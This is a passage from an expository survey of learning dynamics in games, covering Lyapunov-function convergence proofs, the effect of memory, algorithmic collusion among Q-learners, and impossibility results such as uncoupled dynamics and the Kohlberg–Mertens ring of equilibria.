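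These players observe each other's mixes. Faizal and colleagues also study players who see only their own realised payoffs and must estimate what each action would earn. The usual correction is to divide by the action's probability, which makes updates for rare actions very noisy. Softmax probabilities can be exponentially small in 1/T, and earlier analyses without extra exploration gave bounds that grew exponentially in 1/ε. Faizal and colleagues start from even mixes, update strategies much more slowly than payoff estimates, and track how quickly the probabilities approach zero. Their bound grows as 1/ε to a power slightly above 8, so halving the target gap multiplies it by at least 256, compared with about 4 when players observe each other's mixes. These are upper limits, so actual learning may be much faster.

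### When agents approximate payoffs

In large games, agents cannot store a separate payoff estimate for every action in every situation. They instead use function approximation, which computes the estimates with a formula, such as a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable weights than there are estimates.

*Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives each player two sets of weights, one fast and one slow. The player uses experience to update the fast weights, which estimate payoffs, and each round moves the slow weights a small fraction β of the way towards the fast ones. The player's strategy is a softmax of the payoffs that the slow weights predict.

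This resembles smoothed best-response learning, except that the payoff estimates move in straight lines and the strategies do not. In a given situation, let xᵢ be player i's payoff estimates from the slow weights, σ(xᵢ) the resulting strategy and Aᵢ the player's payoff matrix. If the fast weights are accurate, x₁ moves in a straight line towards A₁σ(x₂). Because σ(x₁) does not move in a straight line, the smoothed duality gap no longer works as a Lyapunov function without modification.

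If the payoff matrices were invertible, one could convert the estimates back into opponents' mixes and recover the usual rule. But the matrices may not even be square, and the "mixes" could contain negative numbers, for which entropy is undefined. Chen and colleagues solve both problems with a version of the Moreau envelope, a standard way to extend and smooth a function. Their Lyapunov function simplifies to

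V = Σᵢ minₘ [T KL(m‖σ(xᵢ)) + (32/T) |xⱼ − Aⱼm|²]

where j is player i's opponent. For each player, it looks for a mix m that is close to the player's actual strategy and also explains the opponent's payoff estimates. V is zero only if the actual strategies explain the estimates exactly, which makes them a QRE. Apart from an error proportional to β²/T, each round multiplies V by at most 1 − β/2.

The full theorem bounds the expected duality gap after a number of samples that is polynomial in 1/ε, but it needs strong assumptions:

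- Predicted payoffs must be weighted sums of fixed features.
- These features must be able to represent exactly the payoff updates that arise under every strategy the players can use.
- Every such strategy must keep visiting all situations and provide enough data about all features.
- After each update, the algorithm must pull the fast weights back inside a ball whose radius depends on unknown properties of the game.

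Deep reinforcement learning violates the first assumption, and there is usually no reason to believe the others hold. Chen and colleagues note that their algorithm essentially becomes the deep Q-network, which trains a neural network to predict payoffs, if β is 1 and a neural network replaces the features. But setting β to 1 removes the slow weights, which the Lyapunov argument depends on. Even with linear features, a single agent's estimates can diverge when it combines function approximation with learning from its own predictions and from data that another strategy generated.

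### Agents that ignore their competitors

*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies simpler agents in a more realistic setting. Several firms choose how much to produce, and the market price adjusts gradually to total output. Each firm sees only the price and its own output, and treats its competitors as noise. It fits a linear model to recent data, computes the best plan under that model and follows the plan until the next update. The periods between updates grow longer over time.

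The model is wrong because it leaves out the competitors. But while competitors keep their plans, their influence shows up in the coefficients that the firm estimates. The new plan is therefore close to a best response to what they have been doing. Chu and colleagues assume that the joint best response to any set of plans is closer to equilibrium than those plans were, by a factor of at least ζ < 1. The Lyapunov function is then simply the distance V from equilibrium, with

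V_next ≤ ζV + error

where the error comes from estimation and exploration and shrinks over time. If exploration fades at the standard rate and ζ is small enough, the distance falls as t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. In 200 simulated runs for each of three two-firm markets, the exponent was between 0.25 and 0.27.

They also simulated a four-firm market that violates the assumption on ζ. The market appears to have a single equilibrium, but small joint deviations from it grow by a factor of up to 1.116 per update. All 200 runs ended up alternating between two sets of plans, each the best response to the other.

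A one-round version of this market shows why. If the price falls by 2 for each unit of output and a firm's costs are cq + ½q², its best response to an extra unit from competitors is to cut its own output by 0.4. When all four firms produce one unit too many, each faces three extra units from its competitors and cuts its output to 1.2 below equilibrium. In the next update, each produces 1.44 units too many. With two firms, the initial error of one unit would shrink to 0.4. The instability with four firms comes from taking full steps to the best response. Their outputs would converge if they moved only halfway in each update, as they do under continuous-time best-response dynamics.

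Learning failed in a different way in a two-firm market where some permitted plans make the price unstable. The price grew without limit in 52% of the 200 runs, while the other 48% converged to equilibrium. The outcome depended on which plans the firms happened to try while learning.

Even these firms are far simpler than neural networks or language models. They fit linear models, and their plans can only be linear functions of the price. A language-model agent whose weights stay fixed during play has no learning rate. It changes its behaviour only in response to the text it has seen, so the state of the system includes the record of play, which a function of the current mixed strategies can't capture.

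Chu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement-learning agents learned to collude in repeated markets of this kind, and recent work on the same problem among language-model agents. Collusion can be steady, so agents that have stopped changing their behaviour have not necessarily reached a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

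## What changes when players react to past play?

Most of the proofs so far assume players without memory. When players react to past play, the state of the learning process includes a separate mix of actions for every history they remember. Researchers usually assume that strategies change slowly compared with the pace of play, so each player's payoff is the long-run average that the current strategies would produce. Even in simple games, this average is not linear in the strategies.

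Suppose the first player in matching pennies, who wins when the coins match, remembers the opponent's last action. This player shows heads with probability 0.7 if the opponent last showed heads, and 0.3 if the opponent last showed tails. The opponent has no memory and shows heads with probability y. The first player then shows heads with an overall probability of 0.3 + 0.4y, and the opponent's average payoff is

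−0.4(2y − 1)².

The opponent would earn zero from any y against a first player who always mixed evenly. Here the even mix is the opponent's only best choice, because the first player profits from any lean towards heads or tails. Swapping the first player's two probabilities removes the minus sign and makes the even mix the opponent's worst choice. The Lyapunov arguments for zero-sum games relied on linear payoffs to cancel terms, so they do not carry over directly.

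### When both players remember

Fujimoto and colleagues extended the replicator dynamic to two players who remember the last round. For two-action zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, they proved that memory adds no new equilibria among strategies that give every action positive probability. At equilibrium, both players ignore their memories and use the equilibrium mix of the stage game, since an opponent could exploit any other strategy.

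When players in matching pennies react to the last round, learning does not lead them to the equilibrium. Very close to it, their eight probabilities form four pairs, one for each combination of last actions, and each pair circles as in the ordinary game. Further out, the pairs influence one another. In simulations, play moves away from the equilibrium and spends longer and longer near the edge of the strategy space. Two runs that started with a difference of 0.001 in one probability stayed together until about time 320 and were completely different by time 420. Games with more actions or longer memories showed the same outward drift. Without memory, the players' average strategies would converge to equilibrium, but Fujimoto and colleagues note that with memory, cycles of this kind generally do not converge even on average. Their evidence for the drift comes from simulations and from approximations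 near the equilibrium, but they have not proved it.

### When only one player remembers

Play can converge if one player remembers the opponent's last action and the other has no memory. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for matching pennies using two functions, neither of which would be enough alone.

Let x₁ be the first player's probability of heads after the opponent showed heads, and x₂ the probability after tails. Let q₁ and q₂ be the corresponding log-odds. Under the replicator dynamic,

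q̇₁ = 2y(2y − 1), q̇₂ = 2(1 − y)(2y − 1).

The factors y and 1 − y are there because each history affects the first player's payoff only as often as it occurs. Subtracting gives

d/dt (q₁ − q₂) = 2(2y − 1)²

which is never negative. If the opponent favours heads, the first player shifts towards heads after both histories, but faster after heads, which comes up more often. If the opponent favours tails, the first player shifts towards tails, and does so faster after tails. Either way, the first player becomes more inclined to copy the opponent's last action.

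The other function, D, extends the KL divergence from equilibrium. It adds up the divergences of x₁, x₂ and y from one half. Most of the terms in its rate of change cancel, as they do without memory, but the opponent's current mix also affects what the first player will do next. This effect leaves

dD/dt = −(x₁ − x₂)(2y − 1)².

So D falls if the first player tends to copy the opponent and rises if they tend to do the opposite. For example, at x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.7 and y = 0.6, D rises at a rate of 0.016. There, q₁ − q₂ also rises, at a rate of 0.08, which works towards reversing the sign.

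There are two cases to consider:

- If x₁ never exceeds x₂, then q₁ − q₂ keeps rising without passing zero, so its total rise is finite. By Barbălat's lemma its rate of rise tends to zero, which means that y tends to ½.
- If x₁ exceeds x₂ at some point, it does so from then on, because q₁ − q₂ cannot fall. D then falls, which keeps all three probabilities away from 0 and 1 and x₁ − x₂ above some positive amount. The total fall in D is finite, so y again tends to ½.

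The memoryless player therefore converges to the even mix from every interior starting point. The first player also ends up showing heads half the time overall, but the limits of x₁ and x₂ depend on the starting point.

For larger games, let U be the remembering player's payoff matrix and let X list that player's mixes, with one column for each action the opponent might have played last. If the stage game has an equilibrium that uses every action, and y* is the memoryless player's part of it,

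dD/dt = −(y − y*) · XᵀU(y − y*).

Entry (i, j) of XᵀU is the payoff that the remembering player's mix after the opponent's action i would earn against action j. D falls whenever XᵀU is positive definite for changes in y that sum to zero. Roughly, this means that the remembering player does well when the opponent repeats an action.

In place of q₁ − q₂ there is a whole family of functions. For any list δ of numbers that add up to zero, one for each of the remembering player's actions, define

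H = δ · U(ln X)ᵀδ

where ln X contains the logarithms of the probabilities in X. Each H rises at the rate [δ · U(y − y*)]², so none of them can ever fall. In matching pennies, H is a positive multiple of q₁ − q₂, and its sign determines whether D rises or falls. With more actions, H and XᵀU can disagree. A rising H therefore no longer guarantees that D will eventually fall, and convergence in general zero-sum games remains a conjecture.

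Fujimoto and colleagues tested the conjecture on four-action games in which the actions form a loop, and each beats one of its neighbours and loses to the other, for 2 points. They varied the remaining payoffs:

| Remaining payoffs | Equilibria | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random, between −1 and 1 | One, using every action | The memoryless player converged to it from every start |
| All zero | A continuum | The memoryless player converged to an equilibrium mix that depended on the start |
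| Zero, but −1 if both players choose action 1 | The remembering player must drop two actions | Only the remembering player converged |

In every game they examined, at least one player converged. They describe the last game's equilibrium as unique, but its payoffs allow the memoryless player many equilibrium strategies, including mixing evenly.

An earlier paper, *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023), let the remembering player use both players' last actions. In two-action games, the states in which both players choose their actions with equilibrium frequencies then form two regions, one stable and one unstable. Play can leave the unstable region and reach the stable one, where the memoryless player's payoff is concave, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.3. This theorem is local, although simulations with longer memories and more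 actions also converged.

### A folk theorem for learning

Outside zero-sum games, memory can create many new equilibria because players can reward and punish one another for past play. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if they are averages of stage-game payoffs, and individually rational if each player gets at least their minmax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

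*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the folk theorem for learning agents that remember a fixed number of recent rounds and discount future payoffs. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their pure-strategy minmax value, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, some finite memory length allows a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs as close to these as desired. Subgame-perfect means that the strategies are best replies after every history, including histories that never arise in equilibrium.

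In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The theorem then covers payoffs of 1 each, 0.1 each, and 1.4 for one player and 0.2 for the other.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues then show that learning can sustain all of these equilibria. They first consider Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of estimated future payoffs for every remembered history and action. The agent normally chooses the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores. The theorem has these conditions:

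- The agents' initial tables are close enough to the equilibrium's table.
- The step size for each entry is γ/n, where n counts the updates to that entry, and γ is small enough.

For any η > 0, one can choose the neighbourhood and γ so that, with probability at least 1 − η, the agents' preferred actions match the equilibrium after every history and at all times. Their expected discounted payoffs also stay close to the target.

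The proof uses the smallest gap ξ, over all players and histories, between the values of the best and second-best actions. It requires initial estimates to be within ξ/4 of their equilibrium values. Exploration by other players can distort an estimate, but in the proof the chance of exploring falls as γ/t, where t is the number of rounds. A small γ makes it unlikely that explorations cluster or occur on early visits to a history, when learning steps are large. A later, isolated exploration changes the estimates too little to alter which action looks best.

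If the initial table is within ξ/4, the equilibrium action already ranks first after every history, so the agents intend to play the equilibrium from the first round. The theorem shows that they are unlikely to abandon it, but not how they would find it.

### Histories that never occur

The other half of the result covers a family of gradient-type rules, including projected gradient ascent and a version of the replicator dynamic. Here a player's strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, each specifying an action after every history. With two actions and a memory of two rounds, there are 21 histories and about two million plans. Payoffs are linear in each player's distribution over plans, so the repeated game resembles a very large stage game, and in stage games strict equilibria attract nearby play.

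The resemblance does not extend to histories that never occur. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma plan to cooperate until someone defects and to punish any defection. As long as nobody defects, this plan earns the same as unconditional cooperation, so learning does not favor it. But cooperation is an equilibrium only because the players would punish a defection.

The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to a set of strategy profiles. All profiles in the set leave the same histories unreached and prescribe equilibrium behaviour after all others. If play starts close enough to the equilibrium and the steps are small enough, it converges to this set with probability at least 1 − η. Under gradient ascent in continuous time, the squared distance from the equilibrium is a local Lyapunov function because it falls at every nearby state outside the set. This keeps play close to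 the original equilibrium, where most of the threat of punishment remains. But the dynamics do not reverse movement along the set, so repeated disturbances could gradually eliminate the threat.

These theorems matter for pricing algorithms. Firms could sustain high prices if their algorithms learn to punish a competitor that undercuts them. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". Their theorems support the narrower claim that algorithms already close to a collusive equilibrium can stay there without communicating. The theorems also apply to less collusive equilibria, including ones with prices only slightly above the lowest that punishment can enforce. Since so many outcomes are locally stable, stability alone cannot predict what the firms will charge. The prediction depends on the basins of attraction, which the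 theorems do not measure.

### Basins in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) find the exact basins of attraction for one simple form of memory. Each agent in a large population follows a sequence of three actions, then keeps repeating the last one. Whenever two partners' actions differ, both restart their sequences. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

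At a discount factor of 0.9, the strict equilibria are DDD, which always defects, and DDC, which defects twice and then cooperates. The two rounds of defection serve as a "hazing period" that lowers the payoff from cheating and starting again. Against a DDC partner, an agent earns 26.2 in total by following DDC and 22.0 by following DDD.

Let x_D be the share of the population that follows DDD. The Lyapunov function is

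V = (1 − x_D)/x_D

the ratio of everyone else to DDD. Apart from DDD, no sequence ever earns more than DDC. V therefore falls whenever DDD earns more than DDC, which happens when DDD's share is more than 1.42 times DDC's. This condition also persists once it holds, and LaSalle's principle then shows that the whole population ends up defecting. Below that ratio, the corresponding function for DDC proves convergence to DDC. About 59% of all possible starting populations lead to cooperation.

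Longer sequences allow many more equilibria. With these payoffs and a discount factor close to 1, there are 17 strict equilibria for sequences of seven actions and 129 for sequences of ten. Russell and colleagues have no exact basins for these cases, so they ran simulations from 100,000 starting populations. Sequences with longer hazing periods had the largest basins. The sequence that cooperates as soon as possible is best for the population, but its basin shrank as sequences got longer.

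Other ways of learning can make cooperation much rarer. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners who remember the last round. Each learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Cooperating again lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. Of 100,000 pairs with random initial strategies, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and the vast majority ended in mutual defection.

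The speed of learning can matter too. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study players who remember only the other player's last action. Let q be a player's probability of cooperating after a defection, and let r be how much higher that probability is after cooperation. If you cooperate in a share z of rounds against this player, they cooperate in a share q + rz. With a cost c and a benefit b, your average payoff is

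b(q + rz) − cz = bq + (br − c)z.

Cooperating more therefore pays if r is above c/b, and defecting more pays if r is below it.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who all play one another and follow the gradients of their own payoffs, with c/b = ½. When everyone had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied around the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, forgiveness collapsed first. With varied rates, enough slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point that everyone else got higher payoffs by cooperating.

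Under generous tit-for-tat, r equals c/b, so the other players earn the same however often they cooperate. Generous tit-for-tat is therefore not a strict equilibrium, and the theorems of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues do not apply to it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that cooperation can recover from a disturbance when players learn at different rates, but not when they all learn at the same rate.

### Q-learners that leave mutual defection

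*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners that remember the last round can start out always defecting and learn to cooperate. They learn Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. The paper cites a study of Germany's retail petrol market, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where several competitors used it.

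Pavlov has to be an equilibrium in the first place. A player who defects against it gains once and then suffers a round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. If exploration is rare, this is a bad trade when the discount factor is greater than

(T − R)/(R − P)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. With the payoffs that Russell and colleagues use, this ratio is 1, so no discount factor is high enough. If cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 3, the ratio is ½.

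The proof also needs optimistic initial estimates. Take this last game with a discount factor of 0.6, and suppose the agents start with these estimates:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 2 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 4 |

The agents also prefer to defect after any other history. Without exploration, learning proceeds as follows:

1. Both agents defect and earn nothing, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 2 towards 0. When it drops below 1, both switch to cooperation.
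2. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks from 4 towards 1.875. When it drops below 3, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
3. They now cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 5.

Always defecting is a strict equilibrium, but Q-learners that are defecting can still leave it when their value estimates are far from those that match the equilibrium. A Q-learner's state is its whole table of value estimates, so two agents that currently behave identically can be in different basins of attraction.

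Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker result for agents that explore. If exploration and step sizes are small enough, the agents reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern with high probability. In their simulations, no run achieved cooperation when the agents explored 20% of the time. After initial training against a random opponent, neural-network versions of the agents also moved from defection to Pavlov.

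Both theorems assume self-play, in which the two agents share one table and therefore always change their preferences in the same round. With separate tables, one agent might start cooperating before the other and earn −1 for it. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners keep switching strategies but play Pavlov most of the time. Because play never settles on one strategy, explaining this would require analyzing how often a random process visits each one.

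## When can no Lyapunov function prove convergence to equilibrium?

A strict Lyapunov function for equilibrium must decrease whenever play is not at equilibrium. But a function that never increases must be constant along a closed cycle, because it returns to its starting value after each lap. So if learning has even one cycle away from equilibrium, no strict Lyapunov function exists. The same is true if play only returns arbitrarily close to where it started, as it does when a dynamic is Poincaré recurrent.

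### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which fictitious play cycles. One version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **3** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player does best by matching the column player's action, and the column player does best by staying one action ahead of the row player. From (1, 1), the column player gains by moving to 2, and the row player then gains by following. Play returns to (1, 1) after six such moves, counting these two. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability and earn 1 each.

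Harris's calculation for zero-sum games shows what happens here under best-response dynamics. Let W be the sum of what the two players would earn from best replies. In a zero-sum game W is the duality gap, and it shrinks because the payoffs at the pair of best replies add up to zero. In Shapley's game they add up to 3 at each of the six profiles on the cycle, so

dW/dt = 3 − W.

W has its lowest possible value, 2, at the equilibrium. From almost every starting point, the best replies soon follow the six-profile cycle and never leave it. W then approaches 3, so play moves away from equilibrium no matter how close it started.

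In fictitious play, the players' beliefs cycle too. Each run of the same profile lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before, and the believed probability of each action swings between about 2% and 85%. Averaging over time does not produce convergence here, although it does in matching pennies, where the cycle has only four profiles. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* cites a theorem that time averages fail to converge in two-player games with an interior equilibrium if continuous fictitious play follows a cycle of more than four profiles. It also proves that the replicator dynamic and best-response dynamics have the same stable cycles, so switching between these two rules would not remove Shapley's cycle.

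### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Finding a learning rule that always reaches equilibrium would be easy if players could use any information. In a game with a single equilibrium x*, they could all follow ẋ = x* − x and move straight toward it. But each player would need to know everyone's payoffs to work out x*.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, so no Lyapunov function can prove that one does. An uncoupled rule lets a player respond to everyone's current strategies but not to the other players' payoff functions. The replicator dynamic, best-response dynamics and smooth Q-learning are all uncoupled. The theorem does not assume that players move towards better payoffs or are rational in any other sense.

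The proof uses games close to Jordan's three-player game, in which each player wants to mismatch the next. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the opposite mismatch, and 0 for a match. Every aᵢ is close to 1, and in Jordan's game all three equal 1. Let xᵢ be player i's probability of choosing the first action. In equilibrium every player is indifferent, which requires

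aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) = xᵢ₊₁

where player 1 comes after player 3. Each player's equilibrium mix therefore depends on the payoffs of the player before them, which an uncoupled rule cannot use.

Changing a₃ to 1.04 while leaving the other two at 1 moves the equilibrium to about (0.51, 0.5, 0.5). A rule that converges to equilibrium in every game must be at rest there, so player 1's velocity at this point is zero. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game, so player 1's velocity at this point must also be zero in Jordan's game, even though the point is not an equilibrium of that game.

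The same argument works for every x₁ near 0.5. So in Jordan's game, a small change in player 1's mix does not affect player 1's velocity if the other players stay at 0.5. This makes the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian zero, and by symmetry so are the other two. The eigenvalues then add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

Hart and Mas-Colell assume smooth rules and require nearby play to converge exponentially, so their theorem leaves open whether an uncoupled rule could converge more slowly in all these games. It also rules out only a single rule that works for the whole family, not a different rule for each game.

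The argument also works without mixed strategies. Suppose two players each choose a point in a disc, and near the centre each player's best reply is twice the other's position. Both choosing the centre is a strict equilibrium. If one player stays at a point, the other's rule must lead to the best reply, because in some nearby game the first player has a reason to stay there. But when both players follow such rules, each keeps moving towards a point twice as far from the centre as the other, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the equilibrium is unstable.

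The proof of the 2003 theorem assumes that a player's state consists only of the current strategy. Higher-order learning adds variables to the state, so the eigenvalues no longer have to add up to zero. Toonsi and Shamma conclude that the obstacle in the theorem was the combination of uncoupled learning and a state without these extra variables.

Randomness can also allow convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1, if the game has one. Uncoupled rules can also converge to correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions may be statistically linked, as if a mediator had advised each of them. Hart and Mas-Colell infer that coordination must be present in either the learning rule or the equilibrium.

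### Every dynamic has a Lyapunov function

Even a dynamic that cycles has a Lyapunov function of some kind. Charles Conley proved this in the 1970s for every continuous dynamic on a compact space, using chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it when arbitrarily small jumps are allowed along the way. Two such states belong to the same chain component if the system can get from each to the other with such jumps.

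Conley's theorem says that there is a continuous function V, called a complete Lyapunov function, with two properties:

- V falls strictly along the trajectory from every state that is not chain recurrent.
- V is constant on each chain component and can take a different value on each.

In the coordination game under the replicator dynamic, the chain-recurrent states are the five rest points. The shortfall 2 − u would be a complete Lyapunov function if it did not take the same value at the two corners where the players miscoordinate.

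Matching pennies under the replicator dynamic is the opposite extreme. Every interior state other than the equilibrium lies on a closed loop, and repeated tiny jumps between neighbouring loops can take play from the centre to the boundary and back. On the boundary, play moves along the edges from corner to corner, and a tiny jump is enough to leave each corner. All states therefore form one chain component, and the complete Lyapunov function is constant. The KL divergence also never rises, but it has a different value on each loop, so it does not meet Conley's second condition.

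A trajectory can converge even though every state along it is chain recurrent. This happens in the earlier example of a state moving around a circle at speed 1 − cos θ, where the complete Lyapunov function is again constant.

A complete Lyapunov function thus always exists, but it proves convergence to equilibrium only if the chain-recurrent states are the equilibria. Best-response dynamics meet this condition in matching pennies, since they reduce the duality gap everywhere except at the equilibrium. Does any dynamic meet it in every game?

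### A game with a ring of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that there is not. They distinguish three types of dynamics:

| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I | Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point |
| II | The rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria |
| III | The chain-recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria |

The replicator dynamic is Type I in every game. The BNN dynamic is Type II but can still cycle. Only Type III rules out cycles away from equilibrium.

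The proof uses a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Action 1 is always a best reply. Action 2 is equally good only if the opponent never plays 1, and action 3 only if the opponent never plays 3. If x and y are the players' mixes, the equilibria are therefore the states where

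x₂y₁ = x₁y₂ = x₃y₃ = 0.

These states form a six-sided ring that runs from (1, 1) through (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1) back to (1, 1). Along each side, one player mixes between two actions while the other plays a single action.

Suppose a Type III dynamic exists for this game. The ring is connected, so it is a single chain component, and every trajectory must approach it. After enough time, the dynamic would squeeze the whole strategy space into a thin tube around the ring. A continuous dynamic cannot do this because the tube has a hole and the strategy space does not, just as one cannot pull all of a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

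The Conley index makes this precise. For an attractor, one can compute it by counting the separate pieces and the holes of each dimension in a closed neighbourhood that trajectories never leave. The ring's neighbourhood has one piece and one hole, while the whole strategy space has one piece and no hole. If every state converged to the ring, the two indices would have to agree. They differ, so some states must stay away from the ring forever.

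The index also implies that if the ring is an attractor of a dynamic that can run backwards in time, the states that never approach the ring include a rest point. This rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, so the dynamic cannot be of Type II either.

The theorem covers both continuous time and discrete rounds. It does not require uncoupled learning, so it applies even to players who know the whole game, if their dynamic is continuous, deterministic and without memory.

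*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) states a similar result directly in terms of Lyapunov functions. It concerns a continuous rule that leaves every state in a target set unchanged. If the target contains a hole and the state space can shrink continuously to a point, no continuous V can be zero exactly on the target and fall everywhere else. Such a V would fall by at least a fixed amount per step outside any given neighbourhood of the target. The rule would therefore bring the whole space into that neighbourhood in a limited number of steps without moving the target, which the hole makes impossible.

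The main example is a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The target is the set of states where no player can gain, to first order, from a small change. This set consists of an isolated point and a loop with six edges. The same impossibility result applies to momentum and optimistic methods if their extra variables always return to the same values at the target. It does not apply to random or discontinuous rules, or to rules that move along the target set or aim for one point in it.

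### How much the ring theorem rules out

In the game with the ring, play can still converge to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. For example, it can head straight for (1, 1) and slow to a stop at any equilibrium it meets on the way. Its distance from (1, 1) then falls everywhere except at equilibria. But because this distance varies along the ring, tiny jumps can carry play along the ring to a point further from (1, 1). From there it can leave the ring and travel back through states that are not equilibria. Those states are therefore chain recurrent, and the dynamic is not of Type III.

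Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem excludes only Lyapunov functions that have the same value at all connected equilibria. The restriction still matters for agents that learn from noisy payoffs, because noise can cause the jumps.

The game is also degenerate, meaning that its ring of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games are nondegenerate and have finitely many equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that every nondegenerate game has a Type III dynamic. The dynamic moves play straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total that the players could gain by deviating. In the coordination game, with (A, A) as the target, play reaches it from almost every starting point. Play that starts at (B, B) stays there, and play that starts on the line between (B,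 B) and the mixed equilibrium stops at the mixed equilibrium.

The problem remains for approximate equilibria. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues compute that the approximate equilibria of the game with the ring still surround a hole for ε up to at least 0.09. No dynamic can have exactly these states as its chain-recurrent set. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it applies to a set of games with positive volume. Most of these games are nondegenerate and have a Type III dynamic for exact equilibria, but if ε is much larger than the change in payoffs, their approximate equilibria still form a thick ring.

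### When the function exists but is too hard to compute

The dynamic for nondegenerate games hardly counts as learning, because it requires finding an equilibrium first. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. If players could always compute their next step under this dynamic in polynomial time, one could use those steps to find an equilibrium, and so solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

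Biggar and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that for every game one could compute both the next step of a convergent dynamic and the value of its Lyapunov function V in polynomial time. One could then find a Nash equilibrium by local search, stepping to lower values of V until no lower step remained. The search might take exponentially many steps, but each would be easy to check. All of PPAD would then belong to PLS, the class of such local search problems, and most researchers believe that it does not.

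If this belief is right, any dynamic that converges to equilibrium in every game must either be hard to compute or have a Lyapunov function that is. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the dynamic itself is always hard to compute, even when it has no usable Lyapunov function, but this remains open. They also show that a common type of proof, which uses only the dynamic's values at chosen states, cannot settle the conjecture because those values may give no information about where the equilibria are.

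### Cycles as outcomes

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2019 defining a game's outcomes as whatever its learning dynamics lead to, whether or not these are Nash equilibria. The chain components in Conley's theorem are candidates for these outcomes, especially the sink components, which play cannot leave even with arbitrarily small jumps. Sink components are hard to find directly, so researchers look for them in the game's preference graph.

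This graph has one node for each combination of actions. An arrow connects two nodes that differ in only one player's action, and it points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes in which a path of arrows leads from every node to every other and no arrow leads out. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one node. Shapley's game has a single sink equilibrium, the six-node cycle. Unlike mixed Nash equilibria, sink equilibria are quick to find from the table of payoffs.

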